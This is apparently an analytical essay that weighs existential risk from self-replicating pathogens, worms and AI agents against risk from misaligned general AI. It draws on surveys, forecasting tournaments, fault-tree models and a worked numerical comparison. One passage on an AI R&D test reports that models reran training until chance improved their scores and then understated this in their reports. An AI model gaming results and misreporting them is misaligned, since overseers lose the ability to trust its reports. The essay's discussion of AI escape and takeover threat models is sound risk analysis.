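He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, and that viruses often become less lethal. This is somewhat reassuring as long as the copies depend on computers and power that people maintain. But the copies wouldn't necessarily become milder, because selection favours mildness only when doing harm reduces a replicator's own spread. Defenders might create that pressure by putting most of their effort into removing the most damaging copies, though this would also favour copies that were hard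 to notice.

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), Telmo Menezes argued that a superintelligence would eventually learn to rewrite its own goals, and would make them so simple that it had nothing left to do. He thought only evolution would prevent this, because systems that stop acting do not persist. If he is right, a self-copying population could be a more lasting danger than a single superintelligence. His argument is weak where it assumes that an AI able to rewrite its goals would want to. An AI that cares about making money can foresee that it would make less if it stopped caring, so it has a reason to leave that goal alone. His point about persistence is more plausible, since a copy that lost interest in paying for its servers would soon disappear.

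### Do AI companies still treat self-replication as a warning sign?

Safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies say which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Air and colleagues note that past versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* claims that both companies relaxed these rules as their models improved. By its account, Anthropic's 2023 policy made self-replication one of the triggers for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. In late 2024, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint", which the company would note without automatically tightening safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI reclassified self-replication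 as a research topic, so that ability alone would not bar a model from release.

The dates in Live in the Future don't fit its claim that the rules loosened in near-perfect lockstep with the rising scores. Anthropic's change to a checkpoint came before the May 2025 model that scored 6%, and version 3.0 came three months before Air and colleagues published the 81% result. Self-replication did become a lower priority while models were getting better at it, but the dates don't show that one caused the other, or that the companies changed their rules to let a particular model through. The article suggests a commercial motive, because the skills that let a model copy itself also make it useful for programming.

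There is a more innocent explanation for dropping the self-replication trigger. According to Ngo, researchers introduced self-replication mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly tracked. A company that can test directly for expert hacking or the ability to automate AI research has less need for it. Greenblatt thought it was still a reasonable threshold for limiting danger, since an AI that can't support itself outside a company probably can't do many worse things either. By that reasoning, a company whose model passes the test should look harder for those worse things, and dropping the trigger is defensible only if other tests serve that purpose. The UK's AISI still evaluates self-replication as a precursor to AI escaping human control.

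A test of whether a model can copy itself also doesn't show whether its copies would evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model. Müller and colleagues want all reproduction of AI systems to stay under absolute, centralised human control, and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. A company can apply such rules to models that run on its own computers, but it can dependably apply them to an open-weight model only before publishing it.

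## What do expert surveys and forecasts say?

No large survey appears to have asked people to rank simple replicators against highly capable general AI. An informal poll from 2008 comes closest. Later surveys had more respondents and better methods, but most asked only about AI.

### The 2008 conference survey

In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford answered a questionnaire about disasters before 2100. For each type of disaster, they gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

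| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. Which risk ranks higher therefore depends on the size of the disaster. Their median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, perhaps because they expected an AI able to kill a billion people to go on to kill the rest. For pandemics, the extinction estimate was a fifth of the billion-death estimate, which is consistent with epidemic models in which some people nearly always survive.

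Whether replicators or AI rank higher as an extinction risk depends on whether nanotechnology weapons count as replicators. Medians can't strictly be added, but as a rough guide, pandemics and nanotechnology accidents together come to 2.5%, half the 5% for AI. Including the weapons raises the total to 7.5%. The label "molecular nanotech weapons" could cover self-copying machines or ordinary weapons made in a nanofactory. Phoenix and Drexler thought the ordinary weapons were the more likely danger.

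Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also probably more worried than most. The survey predates modern language models and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, so it is a poor guide to how the same people would answer now.

### Ord's estimates

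In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. He gave misaligned AI about 10% and engineered pandemics about 3.3%. These figures are his own judgement, and he wrote that they were meant to show the right order of magnitude, so a threefold difference is fairly weak evidence that AI is the greater risk. His definition also favours AI more than the 2008 survey's does, because it includes catastrophes other than extinction.

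### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best evidence on how forecasters compare AI with engineered pathogens is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered incentives for careful forecasts and persuasive reasons (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*).

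A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The table shows the medians for AI and engineered pathogens.

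| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

AI ranks above pathogens in every comparison, but the margins vary widely. The experts' figures for AI are three or four times those for pathogens. The superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at less than three times the risk from pathogens, but the risk of extinction at 38 times. Their medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one pathogen catastrophe in 80. The biorisk experts' medians imply one in three for pathogens. These ratios are rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Much of the disagreement about pathogens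 is therefore about how likely mass death is to lead to extinction.

The superforecasters' ranking for catastrophes also depends on which replicators are included. They gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than engineered ones. The two add up to about 1.8%, almost as high as their estimate for AI.

In the experts' column, the AI figures come from AI experts and the rest come from biorisk experts. Each group may exaggerate the danger of its own subject, or people may study a subject because it frightens them. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, provides a better check by comparing how each group ranked the risks. Every group in the tournament rated biological risk below both AI and nuclear risk, for catastrophe and for extinction. The nuclear and biorisk experts gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction, so AI experts' fear of their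 own technology can't explain the whole ranking.

The organisers also handled the two subjects differently, because they worried that a long discussion of how a pathogen could kill everyone might produce dangerous ideas. They asked about it only in short surveys before and after the tournament, and forecasters didn't have to give reasons. Forecasters did debate a milder question, the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 4% among superforecasters and about 10% among biorisk experts. Many forecasters doubted that a state would want a weapon it couldn't aim, while others thought that making a dangerous pathogen would become easier than defending against one.

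Some of the biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, but their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the dates differ and people may round a small number down to zero. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific routes to catastrophe, or that they were thinking of a pathogen released by an AI. They might not have counted an AI as either a state or a "non-state actor", the two kinds of attacker in the questions. If so, the 3% estimate includes some risk from AI.

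### Why did months of debate change so little?

Karger found that forecasts converged very little over the tournament and that participants disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought 22 people together again in April and May 2023, as described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Half were "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other half were "concerned" experts, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

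Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

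The organisers found moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

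This sounds like a feeble result, but a consistent forecaster can't expect any answer to move them far in one particular direction. Today's forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

Take a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives the METR question a 20% chance of a "yes". That sceptic might go up to 3.4% after a "yes" and down to 0.4% after a "no", and the average of the two is still 1%. A "yes" would more than triple this person's estimate, yet leave it far below the concerned group's. (The self-copying experiments of 2026 satisfied only part of the question, because nobody was trying to shut the copies down.)

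Long-term expectations mattered more. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that within the next thousand years AI would lead to at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. A ranking of risks "this century" therefore leaves out most of the danger the sceptics expect from AI.

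The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. To see how much this mattered, the organisers asked both groups how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. The sceptics thought a death toll this large was more likely than an existential catastrophe, but the groups were still far apart.

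Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Superforecasters in the original tournament ranked AI above pathogens, even though a preference for demonstrated danger ought to push simple replicators up the ranking, since plagues have killed millions of people and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

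### Which kinds of AI disaster do researchers expect?

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several explanations was. The answers therefore do not measure how likely such a catastrophe is.

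| Explanation | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10% to 12.5% |
| Many AIs trained by accident to seek influence take control | 10% to 12.5% |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people lose some influence permanently | 10% to 12.5% |
| A war between humans that AI made possible or worse | 10% to 12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war | 10% to 12.5% |
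| Something else | 20% |

(The medians total less than 100% because each comes from a separate set of answers.)

The first three rows involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. So even among people who worked on AI safety, a single superintelligence seizing power was only one of several worries, and 69% had become less confident in that scenario since they entered the field. Respondents were also very unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

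None of the options was a simple replicator. A terrorist's use of AI to design a virus would count as misuse. A small AI worm that nobody controlled would probably fall under "something else", the largest row in the table, but so would many unrelated scenarios. Clarke and colleagues report that researchers described some of the other scenarios in comments and that most had no public write-up.

### What do AI researchers think now?

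AI Impacts has run the largest survey of AI researchers with published results on extinction. In October 2023, it invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the full results in a journal in 2025. (AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its description of the methods lists those results as "coming soon".)

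The researchers asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
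| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The first and second rows can't both be right, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all of them together. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one version of the question, so the wording probably affected the answers. Perhaps people found extinction easier to imagine when the question mentioned a cause.

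The first version has the opposite problem. One respondent complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without giving a mechanism. This is a serious gap for ranking AI against replicators, because a researcher who answered 5% might have been imagining a superintelligence that takes over, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or both.

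In another part of the survey, about half of the respondents rated eleven AI-related scenarios by how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. For AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, "e.g. engineered viruses", 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked lower by extreme concern. The ratings can't show which is the greater catastrophic risk, because the question mixed how likely a scenario was with how bad it would be. They could still mean that researchers worry more about people misusing AI to make replicators than about AI acting on its own. But false information such as deepfakes came first, with 86%, and hardly anyone thinks deepfakes are the most likely cause of extinction.

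*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind such answers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself.

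| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

The case for ranking general AI first depends largely on the second view.

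Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, though it is one of the main arguments for expecting AI to seek power. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas, and Field suggests that clearer explanations would help. Field may be partly right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The tournament's follow-up also casts doubt on the suggestion, because the sceptics read the arguments, could explain them and still hardly changed their forecasts.

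### Do the surveys ask the right question?

No row in the table below compares simple replicators as a whole with highly capable general AI.

| Survey | What it asked about AI | What it asked about simple replicators | Where an AI-designed plague would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Deaths from superintelligence | Engineered pandemics, nanotechnology accidents and perhaps nanotechnology weapons | Possibly under both |
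| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Catastrophe and extinction | Natural and engineered pathogens | Possibly under both |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Kinds of AI catastrophe | Nothing separate | Misuse, war or misaligned AI |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | Engineered viruses that AI helps people make | Under AI |
| Field, 2025 | Beliefs about control and risk | Nothing | Nowhere in particular |
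| Worm survey by Halstead and Righetti, 2025–26 | Models that help hackers | Damage from computer worms | Outside the survey |

The surveys don't list mirror bacteria or self-copying AI agents as separate categories. The later surveys of extinction risk also leave out nanotechnology, whose estimated risk was about as high as AI's in 2008. A total for "simple replicators" from these surveys would therefore mostly reflect the risk from pathogens.

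Overlap between the risks also makes the totals unreliable. The tournament's experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance from engineered pathogens. If the two never overlapped, the chance of one or the other would be about 4%. But if half of the pathogen risk came from plagues that AI designed or released, and both groups of experts had counted them, the total would be 3.5%. Counting those plagues only as pathogen risk would then cut the AI figure to 2.5%. Such plagues might also be left out of both estimates if each group assumed the other was counting them.

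The AI Impacts question includes a world in which AI rules over billions of living people, which the tournament's extinction question excludes. Comparing the AI Impacts figure of 5% for AI with the tournament's 0.01% for pathogens would therefore exaggerate the gap between the two risks.

### How much can anyone trust the numbers?

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In AI Impacts' survey, *Thousands of AI Authors*, the median answer was 5%. When the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard was asked almost the same question before the event, the median was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the self-selected audience, though the surveys were also more than two years apart and worded slightly differently. Individual warnings are even less representative. Axios' *AI's extinction debate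 breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

AI Impacts took more trouble than most to avoid this problem. Its *FAQ* explains that the invitation didn't mention risk and that the organisers paid people to take part. Only 15% of those invited did, but respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. A higher response rate among worried researchers can't have produced that result, although it is unclear how much weight to give forecasts from people who have barely considered the subject.

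Small samples are a particular problem for the comparison with pathogens. Only seven of the tournament's 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey, so their median is the fourth-highest answer. Even if those seven were a random sample of such experts, the true median would have a one in eight chance of lying outside the range from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer. The AI experts' median has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%. That interval includes the biorisk experts' 1% for pathogens, so the experts' ranking of the two risks could easily be an accident of who took part. The superforecasters' interval for AI, 0.10% to 0.75%, is well above their median of 0.01% for pathogens.

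That difference, however, depends on people being able to tell one tiny probability from another. In one experiment by the tournament's organisers, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that a person who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not write 5%. This is a good defence of the AI researchers' median, but a much weaker defence of the superforecasters' comparison of 0.38% with 0.01%, because the form of the question could matter most for numbers that small.

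Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. A forecast of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI implies a 99.62% chance of avoiding it, and a forecast of 3% implies a 97% chance, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a ratio of only 99.62 to 97, or less than 3%.

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts who forecast AI's effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems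 in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. These results are a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but being right about AI's progress in mathematics doesn't make a forecaster right about whether AI will kill people.

Asking more forecasters doesn't help if they all rely on the same arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their answers aren't 241 independent opinions, because the models learned largely from the same human writing.

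*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that a single probability is the wrong tool when uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. If a six-sided die has a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. A single figure would not show how little anyone knows about the unseen sides.

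The tournament's two medians for extinction can be used as a crude range of this kind for each risk, from 0.38% to 3% for AI and from 0.01% to 1% for engineered pathogens. Both groups of forecasters rated AI the more likely cause, but the ranges overlap, so they don't show by themselves which risk is greater.

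## Which assumptions reverse the ranking?

Unlike a forecaster's single figure for each risk, a scenario model sets out the steps behind the estimate, so people who disagree about the ranking can see which step they disagree about.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram with the catastrophe at the top and the events that could cause it branching out below. When an AND gate joins several events, all of them must happen, and when an OR gate joins them, any one is enough.

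The tree starts from a "seed AI", which can improve itself or design better successors until one is superintelligent. A catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

1. An AI can become superintelligent in this way.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the superintelligence becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
4. People try to make its goals safe and fail, or don't try.
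5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values too uncertain. They were also unsure about the shape of the tree. They listed four kinds of safety measure developers could build in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during self-improvement, and anything else that might help. They were unsure whether any one of these would be enough or developers would need all four, so they labeled the gate "AND/OR?".

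Whether the developers need one of the four measures to work or all four can matter more than each measure's chance of failing. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of failing. If one success is enough, the developers fail only when all four measures fail, which happens about 6% of the time. If they need all four, they fail about 94% of the time, so the risk is 15 times as high.

Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. If it is, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe.

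A tree for a simple replicator would need only three conditions: somebody releases it, containment fails, and it kills a large share of humanity. The tree would not need conditions about goals or deterrence. Having fewer conditions doesn't make the catastrophe more likely, because one very improbable condition can lower the overall probability more than several probable ones.

### Comparing pathways

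*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six AI risks on seven dimensions. Environmental damage and conflict between countries matter less here, so the table shows only the other four risks, on the dimensions that separate them most clearly.

| Risk | Does someone intend it? | Who acts? | How many agents? | Path to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
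| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Yes | People | One | Direct |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Varies | One | Direct |
| Sudden loss of control | Varies | AI | One | Direct |
| Gradual loss of control | No | Varies | Many | Through feedback between systems |

On Chin's dimensions, an attack with an AI-designed virus differs from a sudden AI takeover only in who acts and whether anyone intends the harm. None of the seven dimensions covers whether the harmful thing copies itself, so a nerve gas attack and an engineered pandemic belong in the same row, though only the pandemic grows after release. Chin describes the reach of that whole row as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, which can't be right for a pandemic. Chin also treats biological and cyber risks as deliberate misuse, which leaves no clear place for an organism that escapes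 from a laboratory by accident.

Chin's pathways are more useful for ranking because they show where people could step in. They could limit the abilities of the AI design tool to prevent a biological attack, and prepare for a pandemic to reduce the harm. Almost all of Chin's measures against a sudden loss of control come before the superintelligence exists. If that is right, people have fewer chances to stop it, and a model should include a higher probability for the step "nobody stops it in time". However, Chin doesn't estimate probabilities and bases this pathway on a fictional scenario.

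### One decisive event or many smaller ones?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

In the decisive case, one superintelligence gains power as it spreads to nearly every important system, with little to slow it down. In the accumulative case, different AI systems each damage part of society, and the damage to one part makes the others more fragile.

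Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has already displaced many workers, spread false information through public debate and made mass surveillance routine. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people don't trust official information, and governments cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In a scenario like this, a computer worm could be the final shock, even if it would be only an expensive nuisance in a more resilient society. So the harm a replicator can do depends partly on when it arrives. No AI in the scenario has to be superintelligent, and most of the damage comes from systems that neither copy themselves nor seek power. If this is the most likely route to catastrophe, making society more resilient may matter more than deciding which shock is the most dangerous.

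One objection to the accumulative route is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would still have land, books and tools, and might rebuild over centuries. The accumulative route is therefore more convincing as a path to global catastrophe than to existential catastrophe.

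### A worked comparison

This example uses illustrative figures, none of them measured. It covers 20 years and at first counts only catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

For simple systems, assume 0.2 serious releases a year, or four in 20 years. Of these, 5% escape containment, and 1% of those that escape kill a tenth of humanity:

0.2 × 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%

For general AI, assume a 60% chance that somebody builds it within 20 years. If they do, there is a 10% chance that it is dangerously misaligned, then a 40% chance that nobody stops it, and then a 50% chance that a tenth of humanity dies:

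0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2%

The calculated risk from general AI is six times the risk from simple self-propagating systems. Because each calculation multiplies its steps together, the two risks would be equal if any one step for general AI were divided by six, or any one step for simple systems were multiplied by six.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value that makes the risks equal |
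|---|---|---|
| Serious releases a year | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Releases that escape containment | 5% | 30% |
| Escapes that kill a tenth of humanity | 1% | 6% |
| Somebody builds general AI | 60% | 10% |
| It is dangerously misaligned | 10% | 1.7% |
| Nobody stops it | 40% | 6.7% |
| A tenth of humanity then dies | 50% | 8.3% |

Smaller changes can together have the same effect. If all three percentages or rates for simple systems were 1.8 times as high, their risk would also be about 1.2%. The doubt about Barrett and Baum's gate changed the chance of failure by a factor of 15, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking.

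An average based only on ordinary worms and viruses can also miss the most dangerous replicators. Suppose that one release in 200 involves something like mirror bacteria, which always escapes and has a 50% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. This would add one percentage point to the total for simple systems, bringing it to 1.2%.

To compare the risks of human extinction alone, we assume that 1% of catastrophes from simple systems and half of those from general AI lead to extinction. With the original figures, the risk of extinction is 0.002% from simple systems and 0.6% from general AI, which is 300 times as high. If 30% of releases escape, the two are equally likely to cause a global catastrophe, but general AI is still 50 times as likely to cause extinction.

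This lead for AI depends heavily on the assumption that people nearly always survive a catastrophe from a simple system. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' medians implied that a third of catastrophes from engineered pathogens and a quarter of those from AI would end in extinction. With those shares and a 30% escape rate, simple systems rank slightly higher, at 0.4% compared with 0.3% for AI.

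The definition of an existential catastrophe matters too. In the example, there is a 2.4% chance that somebody builds a dangerously misaligned AI and nobody stops it. In half of those cases, deaths stay below the 10% threshold. If permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe even when nobody dies, the AI risk could be as high as 2.4% rather than 0.6%.

### How soon might general AI arrive?

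Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 after rapidly improving itself, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

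Others expect it sooner than Erdil does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development.

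The table puts some of these dates into the example and keeps every other assumption the same. The forecasts concern somewhat different events, so the match is rough.

| Timing assumption | Chance of general AI | Period | Simple systems | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, before 2029 | 20% | 2 years | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo, before 2029 | at least 50% | 2 years | 0.02% | at least 1% |
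| Erdil's median, by 2040 | 50% | 14 years | 0.14% | 1% |
| Much slower progress | 10% | 20 years | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even with Erdil's dates, general AI remains a much greater risk. Timing alone would reverse the ranking only if progress were much slower than either researcher expects. In this example, simple systems add 0.01 percentage points of risk a year, so their total risk would take 120 years to reach 1.2%, or 20 years if 30% of releases escaped.

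Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can take over AI research and so speed up its own development. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train a language model, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

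Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and their reports understated or omitted this. Newer models that had probably been exposed to the human method still failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they describe its progress as exceptionally fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more support to the early dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding, which is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders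 can't check the reasoning in full.

These results are compatible because an assistant can double a laboratory's pace by writing code and running experiments even if it cannot choose and complete a research project alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found a gap between these two kinds of work. When they asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that support the same conclusion.

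Patel argues that this gap may not delay AI research for long. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics without showing much ability to ask deep new questions, and AI companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models. Owen and Bye's result counts against this argument, because their task had a measurable score and the models still failed. But it is only one task, and better models have already appeared.

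An early arrival would also change other steps in the calculation. Barrett and Baum note that researchers would have less time to learn how to make AI safe. But computers would be slower, which might make the AI's self-improvement more gradual and easier to contain. If an early arrival doubled the chance of dangerous misalignment from 10% to 20%, the chance that nobody stopped the AI would have to halve, from 40% to 20%, to cancel the effect.

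### What if one risk changes the other?

The two risks are separate in the example so far, but general AI could help both the people who release replicators and the people who try to contain them.

If AI made releases four times as common but halved the share that escaped, the risk from simple systems would double, to 0.4%. To make it equal the 1.2% from misaligned AI, releases would have to become 12 times as common with the same improvement in defence. (This counts every replicator that people release under simple systems. Counting the extra releases against AI instead would increase its lead.)

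Whether AI helps attackers or defenders first may matter more than the final balance between them. Suppose AI makes releases ten times as common for the whole 20 years, and after five years also cuts the escape rate to a tenth of its previous value. The annual risk then returns to its original level. The first five years add 0.5 percentage points of risk and the remaining 15 add 0.15, so about three quarters of the total comes before the defences improve.

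A delay of this kind is plausible in biology. Sotos argues that a microbe can spread widely before anyone has developed and distributed a countermeasure. Repairing a living body also takes deeper knowledge than harming it, and a medicine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. AI might shorten the search for a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

### Which safeguards help against both?

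Every safeguard makes at least one step toward catastrophe less likely. Some safeguards mainly affect one of the two risks, while others affect steps that both share.

| Safeguard | Against simple systems | Against misaligned general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Leaves a worm fewer machines to infect | Closes some routes, but the AI can look for others |
| Screening of DNA orders | Makes it harder to build a dangerous pathogen | Blocks one possible weapon |
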